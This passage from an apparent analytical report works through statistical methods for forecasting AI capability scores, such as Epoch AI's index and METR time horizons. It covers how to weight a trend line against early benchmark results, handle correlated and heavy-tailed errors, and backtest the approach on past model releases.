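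If an index assumes that new models are usually better than old ones, combining it with the trend would count the trend twice. Suppose such an index had made the adjustment above and gave the new model 162.9 instead of 160. A forecaster who combined this figure with the trend again would get 163.9, in effect giving the trend 65% of the weight instead of 49%. She would think her error was 1.7, but it would be 2.2. Using the four-axis version of the ECI risks this double counting.

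She also has to fit the trend line without the new model. If the model sets a record, Epoch AI may add it to the series, and the published line will then be fitted partly to the scores she wants to compare with the trend.

Some dependence remains even if she does all this, because the trend line runs through capability scores from the same joint fit, as in Ho and colleagues' original version. Epoch AI notes that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in its model. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of a popular new benchmark, it also overestimates the capability of both the new model and the recent models at the end of the trend line. The two reference models are another source of shared error, because Epoch AI fixes them 20 points apart, so an error in the measured gap between them stretches or shrinks the whole scale.

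The shared error won't make a forecast of the ECI as published on a certain date less accurate, because the published figure will contain most of the same error. It will make the forecast less accurate if she is forecasting a different measure, or if Epoch AI revises its difficulty estimates before the target date. With a correlation of 0.3 between the trend's error and the partial estimate's, the best weight in the example would only change from 51% to 52%. But the combined error would rise from 2.1 to 2.4, so ignoring the correlation mostly makes the forecaster overconfident.

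The problem is worse for time horizons, because METR supplies both the trend and the new measurement. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative results on AI progress, 52 of them from METR's time-horizon tests. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 results are equivalent to equal shares from 1.85 sources. Costa selected the results rather than trying to include every published one, and results from the same source don't necessarily share errors. But comparing 52 results from one set of tasks can't reveal an error that the tasks cause.

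Both estimates must also come from the same version of the test. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions of its task set. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39).

### The break-even point

The number of benchmarks it takes to match the trend depends on their errors and on how much of the error they share. Suppose the trend has an error of 3 ECI points, each benchmark has an error of 4, and the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3. These inputs are illustrative. The formula for correlated scores gives the squared error of the average over n benchmarks:

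16 × (0.3 + 0.7/n) = 4.8 + 11.2/n

With two benchmarks, the squared error is 10.4, still worse than the trend's 9. With three, it is 8.5, slightly better than the trend. The three-benchmark case is the example from the start of the section, where the partial results got 51% of the weight.

An uncorrected bias can greatly increase the number of benchmarks the forecaster needs. If all the early scores are 2 points too high, their average has a mean squared error of 4 + 4.8 + 11.2/n. With 56 benchmarks this equals the trend's error of 9, so the forecaster needs 57 to beat the trend. If the bias is above 2.05 points, no number of benchmarks is enough.

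The trend's error matters just as much. The table keeps the other inputs the same.

| Trend error (ECI points) | Benchmarks needed to beat the trend | Benchmarks needed with a bias of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 2.5 | 8 | no number is enough |
| 3 | 3 | 57 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is realistic for a model that sets a record. The fourth is realistic for an unspecified model below the frontier, once the forecaster has corrected for such models' average distance from the line. The number of benchmarks needed also depends on how correlated their errors are. With a trend error of 3 and no bias, two benchmarks would be enough if their errors were independent, nine would be needed at a correlation of 0.5, and no number would be enough at 0.6.

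Partial results are useful long before break-even, the point where they forecast better on their own than the trend does. Adding one benchmark with an error of 4 reduces the forecast error from 3 to 2.4. Adding three benchmarks reduces it to 2.3, even if they have an uncorrected bias of 2 points.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit is often very low. With a correlation of 0.3, three benchmarks are worth 1.9 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7, and no number is worth more than 3.3. A trend with an error of 3 is worth 16/9, or about 1.8, independent benchmarks. The trend therefore keeps at least 35% of the weight in this example, however many benchmark scores are released.

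This is also why the forecaster can't add correlated scores to the Kalman formula one at a time. Pei and colleagues prove that adding estimates one by one loses nothing, but only if their errors are uncorrelated. If she added ten benchmarks this way as though they were independent, she would think her error was 1.2 points when it was really 2.1, no better than she could get from three benchmarks with the right weights. After each new score, she should recalculate the average of all the scores and combine it with the original trend forecast.

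### A prior worth two observations

An entry in a 2026 competition shows the same kind of weighting on real AI data. The competition asked programs to predict whether an AI system would succeed on items from a benchmark, given between 0 and 31 of its results on other items. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, started from an average success rate in public evaluations, taken from the same model's record where there was enough of one. They treated this starting estimate as though it were two observed results, so that after n real results:

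weight on the starting estimate = 2 / (n + 2)

The starting estimate has half the weight after two results and 6% after 31. Ergun and colleagues also tried other strengths for the starting estimate on 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks. The error in this table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The error combines six stages, from no results to 31. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25.

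| Results the starting estimate counts as | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.209 |
| 32 | 0.229 |

Giving past data too much weight did more harm than giving it too little. On average, the past data didn't help. Starting every prediction at 50%, again with a strength of two, gave an error of 0.1996, compared with 0.2003 for starting at the rates from public evaluations. For 46 of the 79 pairs, the program had no usable record for the particular model and started from a general average, which was close to 50%. Ergun and colleagues had used these 79 pairs repeatedly while developing the program, so the best strength could differ on new data.

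A capability trend deserves more lasting weight than this starting estimate, for two reasons. First, the trend is specific to the new model's release date, whereas a general success rate gives little information about any one system. Second, early scores used to forecast a general index have a shared error that more results can't remove. The competition's results had no such error because they came from random items on the same benchmark that the program had to predict.

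### When the two disagree

Suppose the trend still puts the model at 166, but three benchmarks imply 154. Given the errors of 3 and 2.9, the gap should typically be about 4.2 points, and a gap of 12 or more should occur only 0.4% of the time. The precision-weighted average is 159.8, which is about two standard errors from each estimate, so it is far off if either one is right.

The formula also gives the same error of 2.1 whether the gap between the estimates is one point or twelve. This is because it assumes normal errors, which make very large misses almost impossible, so a 12-point gap can only mean that both estimates missed by a moderate amount. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of work on the alternative, which is to use heavy-tailed error distributions, where large misses are rare but possible. If one source has such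 a distribution, the combined estimate moves towards the other source as the gap grows, and in the limit the heavy-tailed source can have no influence.

A forecaster has good reason to give the trend forecast heavy tails, because its errors are usually small but a new training method can make it wrong by a lot. The 13 record-setting models are enough to estimate the usual scatter, but not the size of a miss that happens once in fifty releases. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi make the same point about clinical trials, where past studies may provide a lot of information about the likely result and very little about the tails.

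One option is to replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails. Another is a mixture of two cases. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) uses such a mixture to bring earlier studies into the analysis of a new one:

prior = (1 − p) × informative prior + p × vague prior

Here p is the probability that the earlier information is irrelevant. For an AI trend, the forecaster might give a 90% chance that the trend continues, with an error of 3, and a 10% chance that it has broken. If it has broken, she still centers the forecast on the trend line, but with an error of 10.

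After the scores come out, she checks how well each case predicted them. The gap between the line and the benchmarks should typically be 4.2 points if the trend continues and 10.4 points if it has broken. A 12-point gap is about 12.6 times as likely in the second case, so the odds that the trend has broken rise from 1:9 to 12.6:9, or a probability of 58%. The precision-weighted average is 159.8 if the trend continues and 154.9 if it has broken. Weighting these by the probability of each case gives 157.0.

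The table compares the three methods when the trend forecast is 166 and the partial estimate has an error of 2.9. The t distribution has three degrees of freedom, which makes its tails very thick, and its middle half covers the same range as that of the normal distribution.

| Partial estimate | Normal errors | Student's t for the trend | Mixture | Probability of a break in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
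| 163 | 164.5 | 164.5 | 164.4 | 5% |
| 160 | 162.9 | 162.7 | 162.7 | 10% |
| 154 | 159.8 | 157.0 | 157.0 | 58% |
| 148 | 156.8 | 150.0 | 149.5 | 99% |

When the gap is small, all three methods give almost the same answer. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) requires this of a heavy-tailed prior, so that the protection does little harm when there is no conflict. At a gap of 12 points, the partial results have an effective weight of 75% instead of 51%, and at 18 points about 90%. The error bars are also wider at 12 points, with an error of 3.1 for the t distribution and 3.5 for the mixture, instead of 2.1.

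For a single model, a large gap often means the forecaster used the wrong trend, as with DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro. She can account for this in the mixture by centering the second case 8.7 points below the line, which is the average shortfall of models behind the frontier.

For example, she might think a new flagship has a 70% chance of setting a record. If it does, she expects the trend value of 166, with an error of 1.4. Otherwise she expects 157.3, with an error of 4. One benchmark, also with an error of 4, then implies 160. This raises the chance that the model didn't set a record from 30% to 44%. Her estimate is now 165.3 if it set a record and 158.7 if it didn't. The weighted average, 162.4, has the smallest expected squared error, but the model's real ECI is more likely to be near one of the other two numbers. If her decision depends on whether the model set a record, she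 should report both estimates and their probabilities.

Heavy tails on the trend protect the forecast only if the measurements are reliable. METR's 270-hour time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was a worse guide than the trend. Measurements need heavy tails too when the testers used an unfamiliar harness or found signs of cheating. If both sources have equally heavy tails, a large gap between them doesn't favor either one, and the forecaster needs more evidence. She should decide how reliable each source is before she sees the gap, or she will be tempted to discard whichever estimate she dislikes.

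### Weights from past errors, or equal weights

In all these examples the forecaster knows the errors, but in practice she has to estimate them, most obviously from past errors. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) used each method's past errors to weight two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

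Since then, researchers have developed many more elaborate ways to estimate weights, but a simple average often does as well or better. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review over 50 years of evidence in *Forecast combinations* and conclude that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on many kinds of data, an equally weighted average came third on yearly series. A study of forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment also found few schemes that outperformed a simple average.

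Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in the estimated weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give a formula for the damage. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the current forecasts, then:

added squared error = variance of the estimated weight × variance of the gap between the forecasts

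Equal weights add error too, because the best weight usually isn't exactly 50%:

added squared error = (best weight − 0.5)² × variance of the gap between the forecasts

The second term is the same in both formulas, so estimated weights are better only if their typical error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and 50%.

In the running example, the best weight is 51% and the variance of the gap is 17.5, so equal weights add only 0.003 to the squared error. If the forecaster estimates both variances from five past releases and the errors are normally distributed, the weight will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. That adds 0.7 to the squared error and raises her combined error from 2.1 to 2.3. She would need about 1,400 past releases before estimated weights beat equal ones.

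With five past releases, estimated weights are more accurate than equal weights only if the best weight is below about 30% or above about 70%, which can happen for a record-setting model. If the trend has an error of 1.4 and four benchmarks together have an error of 2.8, the partial results should get only 21% of the weight. Equal weights would give an error of 1.5, slightly worse than the trend alone. Weights estimated from five past releases would give about 1.35, and the best weights 1.25. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when the two methods seem about equally accurate, but not when one is clearly better.

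Five cases is a realistic sample size. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of training compute, and a forecaster would need both to test how time horizons trend with compute.

Correlations between the two forecasts' errors are even harder to estimate. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warn that these estimates can be very unstable without a large data set, especially when the correlations are high. Errors in the estimates can also produce absurd weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the correlation is higher than the smaller error divided by the larger one, the formula gives the less accurate forecast a negative weight. With errors of 1.4 and 2.8, this happens at any correlation above 0.5. A high early score would then lower the combined forecast. Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlation when estimating weights, which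 keeps both weights between 0 and 1. The forecaster should still allow for the correlation in her error bar.

The best weights also change over time. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that structural breaks (lasting changes in the process being forecast) are believed to make estimated weights less stable. A forecaster who weighted the trend by its errors from before September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, would have relied on it too much that autumn.

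Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the puzzle comes partly from how researchers produce and compare combinations. Researchers' tests often have too little power to detect that optimized weights are better, so they favor the simple average by default. More efficient estimation methods can avoid this where they are feasible. But the paper's example uses daily financial returns, which are far more plentiful than AI model releases.

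A forecaster can get some of the benefit of unequal weights without relying on a handful of past misses by calculating the weights from each method's error. She can estimate the trend's error from the scatter around its line and the partial results' error from the noise in each benchmark, as in the break-even calculation. If the calculated weights fall between about 30% and 70%, using 50% instead adds little error. Outside that range, she should use the calculated weights and check them against past misses.

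### When to stop adding benchmarks

Running another benchmark or waiting for another score is worthwhile if the expected reduction in error is worth more than the cost and delay. The table uses the same illustrative benchmarks as before, with an error of 4 points each and a correlation of 0.3. The weights are for a trend error of 3 points.

| Benchmarks | Error of partial results alone | Weight on partial results | Combined error, trend error 3 | Combined error, trend error 1.4 |
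|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none available | 0% | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 36% | 2.40 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 3.22 | 46% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 51% | 2.09 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 54% | 2.03 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.65 | 56% | 1.99 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 57% | 1.96 | 1.23 |
| 7 | 2.53 | 58% | 1.93 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 2.49 | 59% | 1.92 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 60% | 1.90 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 2.43 | 60% | 1.89 | 1.21 |

If the trend error is 3 points, the first benchmark reduces the error by 0.6 points, and the next nine together reduce it by only another 0.5. No number of further benchmarks would bring the error below 1.77 points.

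The tester needs to put a value on accuracy to apply the rule. Suppose each one-point reduction in squared error is worth $1,000 to her and each benchmark costs $200 to run. The second benchmark reduces the squared error from 5.8 to 4.8, which is worth about $940. The fourth is worth $260 and the fifth $170, so she should stop after four. If the trend's error is only 1.4, the first benchmark is worth about $210 and the second about $100, so she should stop after one.

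These values assume that every benchmark is of the same kind. After three of them, adding a fourth whose error is unrelated to the others would reduce the combined error to 1.85, which is lower than seven more of the original kind would achieve. The next benchmark should therefore test something the first ones didn't, and ideally come from a different tester. If she suspects a shared bias, she should spend the money on an independent rerun of an early result.

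With normal errors, the tester can make this table before launch, because the combined error doesn't depend on the scores. With a heavy-tailed trend, she should revise her plan when the first scores arrive. If they agree with the trend, she can stop as planned. If they are 12 points away, the error is above 3 again, and another benchmark is more useful because it can help show whether the trend has broken.

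A forecaster who waits for other people's scores pays nothing for the tests, but the delay costs her money. If each day without a forecast costs her $50, the fifth score, worth $170, justifies waiting three days but not four.

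## Testing the procedure on past model releases

The weights in the last section depend on errors that the forecaster has to assume or estimate. She can check them with a backtest. For each past release, she forecasts the model's capability from the data available at the time, then compares the forecast with the later result.

### Rules for a fair backtest

A backtest is fair only if every number the forecast uses was public on the day of the forecast. This is harder to ensure for scores than for release dates. The BenchPress data give a source for every score, but the sample record that Zeng and Papailiopoulos print has no publication date, so a forecaster would have to look up when each leaderboard result appeared.

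To convert a new model's early benchmark scores into capability estimates, the forecaster should use curves fitted only to earlier models. If the new model is the first to do well on a hard benchmark, its score helps determine that benchmark's difficulty when the curves are next fitted. Converting the score with those newer curves would give a figure close to the model's published ECI, making the early result look more accurate than it was. The forecaster should also choose her bias corrections and weights using only earlier releases.

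The forecast should be a range of outcomes with probabilities, because the mean squared error of a single number doesn't show whether the forecaster's stated uncertainty was right. A scoring rule is called proper if she gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. The logarithmic score is proper. It rewards her for having given a high probability to what happened. For a normal distribution, leaving out a constant, it amounts to this penalty:

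penalty = ln(error) + miss² / (2 × error²)

If two forecasters both miss by 1 ECI point, the one who stated an error of 1 gets a penalty of 0.5 and the one who stated an error of 3 gets 1.2. If both miss by 6 points, the penalties are 18 and 3.1. A forecaster who finds this penalty too harsh on rare large misses can use the continuous ranked probability score, which is also proper but grows only in proportion to the miss for large misses.

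A backtest on thirty models is rarely thirty independent tests, because a new training method can push many models above the trend at once, and a change to the index can shift all their scores together.

### BenchPress on newly released models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. They chose this period before looking at any errors. For each model, they fitted the method only to models released earlier, gave it one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest. They repeated this with ten random draws. The median error fell from 9.20 percentage points with one known score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

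Part of that fall comes from counting each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores, so when ten are revealed, ten of the 21 errors are zero and the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. The reported figure of 0.5 points is therefore almost no guide to the error of a typical prediction.

The effect is weaker for models with many scores. The table gives the middle result in each group, calculated from the 27 individual results.

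| Models | Share of zeros with ten known scores | One known score | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 models with 21 to 28 scores | 36–48% | 9.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 9 models with 43 to 79 scores | 13–23% | 9.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The two groups start equally hard to predict, but with ten known scores the reported error is three times as large in the second group. Even the second group's figures include some zeros. If the real errors follow a bell curve, the medians without the zeros would be about 9, 6 and 5 points. The first few scores therefore help a lot, but going from five to ten helps much less than it appears to in the headline figures.

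Data from more earlier models made little difference. For the first nine models in the test, the method used data from 23 to 34 earlier models, and the median error with five known scores was 5.0 points. For the last nine, it used data from 48 to 59 earlier models, and the median error was 4.7 points.

Predicting scores in this test is probably easier than at a real launch, where the developer chooses which scores to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also dropped any hidden score for which the method produced no prediction, which can happen if no earlier model was tested on the benchmark.

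It also compares a few scores with more scores, and includes no forecast from a time trend. In Pimpale and colleagues' test, a model's other benchmark scores predicted the remaining score better than its release date did, but five of the model's six scores were already known. The ECI allows a test closer to the forecaster's problem.

### The trend on record-setting models

A forecaster can backtest Epoch AI's trend line using only its published scores. She fits a line to the scores of the first six record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to GPT-5, and uses it to forecast the seventh. She then adds the seventh, refits the line and forecasts the eighth, and so on. The scores are from Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026, except for GPT-6 Astra's 166, which came later.

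| Model | Forecast ECI | Actual ECI | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 152.6 | 150.3 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.9 | 155.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 156.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.2 | 158.6 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 161.7 | −2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.8 | 162.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 165.3 | 166 | −0.7 |

The typical miss is 1.4 points, which matches the 1.3 to 1.4 that the error formula gave for forecasts a few months ahead. Forecasting no change from the previous record would have missed by 2.3 points, so the trend's squared error is a little over a third of the no-change forecast's. Five of the last six forecasts were too low, which could mean growth has sped up slightly.

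This backtest breaks two of the rules. It uses earlier models' scores from September 2026, although some were different when the forecasts would have been made. Refitting the first line to scores from around the end of 2025 changes the forecast for GPT-5 Pro by only 0.3 points, so this probably matters little. The more serious problem is that the forecaster already knows which models will set records.

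### Nine models with early and later scores

Two editions of the ECI let us compare early results with the trend on the same models. Epoch AI's edition from around the end of 2025 includes nine models released since the start of October. They had been out for about two weeks to three months, so their scores were still incomplete. The September 2026 edition gives a more settled score for each.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 wants to predict those later figures. She can use the early ECI as it stands. For the trend forecast, she fits a line to the early-edition scores of the six record-setting models up to GPT-5 and gets growth of about 15 points a year. Most models don't set records, so she subtracts 6.5 points from the trend forecast for each new model. This is how far below the line the 17 models in that edition released between June and September 2025 were on average.

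She can also set the weights in advance. The 17 earlier models' distances from the line varied by 3.8 points around their average. The ranges published with the nine early scores imply an error of about 1.8 points, if they are 90% intervals like those in the later edition. The early scores therefore get 82% of the weight. The last three columns show each forecast minus the September 2026 figure.

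| Model | ECI, end of 2025 | ECI, September 2026 | Early score's miss | Trend's miss | Combination's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 150.3 | 0.0 | −3.9 | −0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | −2.5 | +3.8 | −1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 146.1 | −1.1 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 150.3 | 149.6 | +0.6 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | +0.9 | −4.9 | −0.1 |
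| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 150.0 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | 146.5 | −1.9 | +2.2 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | −1.3 | −4.2 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 151.7 | +1.2 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| Typical miss | | | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.9 |

The early score was closer than the trend for all nine models, and its squared error was about a sixth as large. Averaging the two with the weights chosen in advance reduced the typical miss from 1.3 points, for the early score alone, to 0.9. Equal weights would have raised it slightly, to 1.4. This fits the rule from the last section that equal weights are a poor choice when one method is clearly better.

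The forecaster can judge whether these differences could be luck by checking how much the difference in squared error varies across models. The trend's squared error was larger than the early score's by 8.3 on average, with a standard error of 2.7. That would be strong evidence of a real difference if the nine cases were independent. The combination's squared error was smaller than the early score's by 0.8 on average, with a standard error of 0.6, which could easily be chance.

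Some of the error in the early scores came from changes to the index rather than from new results for the models. The two editions share 31 models from the first half of 2025, and most of those models' scores were probably in by the end of that year. Their ECIs typically changed by 0.6 points between editions, compared with 1.3 for the nine newer models. Changes to the index would therefore account for only about a fifth of the newer models' squared change. The rest probably reflects results that arrived after the early edition.

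The comparison favors early scores in some ways. All nine models already had enough results for Epoch AI to give them an ECI, which a model may not have on launch day. The early edition's curves were also fitted with the nine models included. The later ECI presumably still includes most of the early scores, so the two figures share some errors. The early score is therefore a good forecast of the published ECI, but it may be a worse forecast of how the model would do on entirely new tests.

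For the two models in the table that set records, the forecaster might have used the line without subtracting 6.5 points. That forecast would have been 2.6 points too high for GPT-5 Pro and 1.6 too high for Gemini 3 Pro. The early scores were still closer, but two cases are too few to show that early scores are usually closer.

### o1-preview, September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first two reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Its ECI is 135.8. The trend forecast depends on which earlier models the forecaster uses.

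| Trend | Growth per year | Forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through all five record-setters from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 points | 129.2 | −6.6 |
| Line through the last four of them | 11.5 points | 132.6 | −3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 plus 6 points a year | 6 points | 131.4 | −4.4 |

The third forecast uses hindsight, because its rate of 6 points a year comes from Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, which includes models released up to February 2025. The five models available in September 2024 gave a rate less than half as high, because the highest ECI to date barely rose between March 2023 and February 2024. The forecast based on all five models was below the ECI of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already available. The highest ECI to date can't fall, so the forecaster should have raised the forecast to at least 130.0.

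The scores published at launch would have beaten the five-model line if they implied any ECI between 129.2 and 142.3, so they didn't need to be very accurate. Four benchmarks with the errors assumed in the last section, 4 points each with a correlation of 0.3, have a combined error of 2.8 points. Unbiased scores with that error would fall in this range 98% of the time. If OpenAI's choice of benchmarks had made the scores 3 points too high on average, they would fall in it about 90% of the time. Unbiased scores would have beaten the four-model line about 75% of the time.

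Combining the launch scores with the trend forecast would have done worse than using the scores alone. Suppose the launch scores implied exactly the correct value, 135.8. The five models lie close to their trend line, so the formula gives the trend forecast an estimated error of only 1.5 points. The launch scores therefore get only 24% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 130.8, five points too low. Equal weights would have given 132.5.

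Allowing for a break in the trend helps only a little. If the forecaster had given a break a 10% chance, as in the earlier mixture, the launch scores would have raised that chance to 19% and her estimate to 131.6. The change is small because the gap of 6.6 points, though large compared with the trend's stated error, is not large compared with the uncertainty in four scores. For a bigger change, she would have needed more precise early results or a wider error for the trend from the start. The wider error would have been reasonable, since the trend was based on only five models, one of them almost a year older than the rest.

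Nobody could have made these exact forecasts at the time, because the paper behind the ECI came out in 2025. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's index gave o1-preview a score of 135.2, but the difference from the score used here is far too small to change which method was more accurate.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

Two years later, the trend forecast was more accurate. For GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it was less than a point below the actual ECI of 166.

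One of the most striking launch scores, 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, suggested a much higher ECI. The calculation that treats a benchmark as a sensor had converted a 95% score on that test to an ECI of 176, with an error of 4. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that day, 162.0 to 170.8, corresponds to a trend error of about 2.7, so 3 is a reasonable value to use. The early score would then get 36% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 169.2. The early score alone missed by 10 points, the combination by 3.2 and the trend by 0.7.

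Using the actual score of 98% raises the implied ECI to about 181. It also changes the error by an amount that depends on how noisy scores are near the top of the curve. The trend error in the table stays at 3.

| Assumed noise in the score | Error of implied ECI | Weight on early score | Combined estimate | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 percentage points at every score | 9.6 | 9% | 166.7 | +0.7 |
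| 10 points at a score of 50%, shrinking towards 100% | 7.0 | 16% | 167.7 | +1.7 |
| 3.8 points at a score of 50%, shrinking towards 100% | 2.7 | 56% | 173.8 | +7.8 |

The first row gives the best forecast, although scores so close to 100% can't be that noisy. The last row has a more realistic shape but probably too little noise. A forecaster can avoid the problem by following Epoch AI's rule of requiring scores between 10% and 90%. She would have left out this score and kept the trend forecast of 165.3 until more useful results arrived.

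Astra's score comes from the corrected version of FrontierMath, but the curve may be based largely on scores from the original, faulty version. If those scores were not rescaled, the curve would overstate the benchmark's difficulty and therefore the capability implied by Astra's score. The implied ECI of 181 is also very rough because the curve's slope comes from a simple model meant as an illustration.

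One saturated score gave a poor forecast, but that doesn't show that early results in general were worse than the trend. As described earlier, Astra's mathematics results alone implied 170 and its software results implied 164. Their average, 167, was one point too high, which is about as accurate as the trend. A forecaster with a few unsaturated scores from each subject could have done well with either method.

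### Scoring the stated uncertainty

These cases can also test how wide the trend's error should be. The table shows the logarithmic penalty for the eight forecasts for record-setting reasoning models and for the five-model forecast for o1-preview. Lower totals are better. The mixture again allows a 10% chance of a break, with an error of 10, and otherwise uses the first row's small error.

| Stated distribution | Penalty, eight record-setters | Penalty, o1-preview | Total |
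|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, error 1.4 (1.5 for o1-preview) | 6.5 | 9.5 | 16 |
| Normal, error 3 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Mixture | 7.1 | 4.8 | 12 |

The narrow distribution is best for the eight ordinary releases, but a single break in the trend more than cancels its advantage. Setting the error to 3 gives the best result for the break but is too large for the other releases. The mixture comes second in both columns and has the lowest total.

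The result depends on one break in nine cases, and nobody knows how often such breaks occur. Compared with the narrow distribution, the mixture raises the penalty by about 0.08 for each ordinary release and lowers it by 4.7 for o1-preview, the one break. The mixture would still have the lower average penalty if a break of that size happened once in sixty releases.

A forecaster with a very short record can get much of this protection without guessing the probability of a break by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution. The normal distribution treats the scatter around the line as known, while Student's t accounts for the fact that five models give only a rough estimate of it. With the three degrees of freedom left after fitting a line to five points, this change cuts the penalty on o1-preview from 9.5 to 4.4.

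### An expert panel on time horizons

Experts can also give too little weight to recent results. In a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute panel, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR had already measured one of 3.1 hours in May.

The target is a record, so it can't fall below the existing measurement unless METR revises that measurement. The measurement is only 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast, which would be right only if the record rose by about 10% in the remaining seven months. If the horizon instead kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of the year.

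That trend could slow, and experts who answered before May could not have known about the measurement. But a forecaster who starts from their median should update it as soon as a new result comes out. This one measurement rules out almost everything below the median, so she should move her central estimate well above 3.4 hours even if she expects progress to slow.
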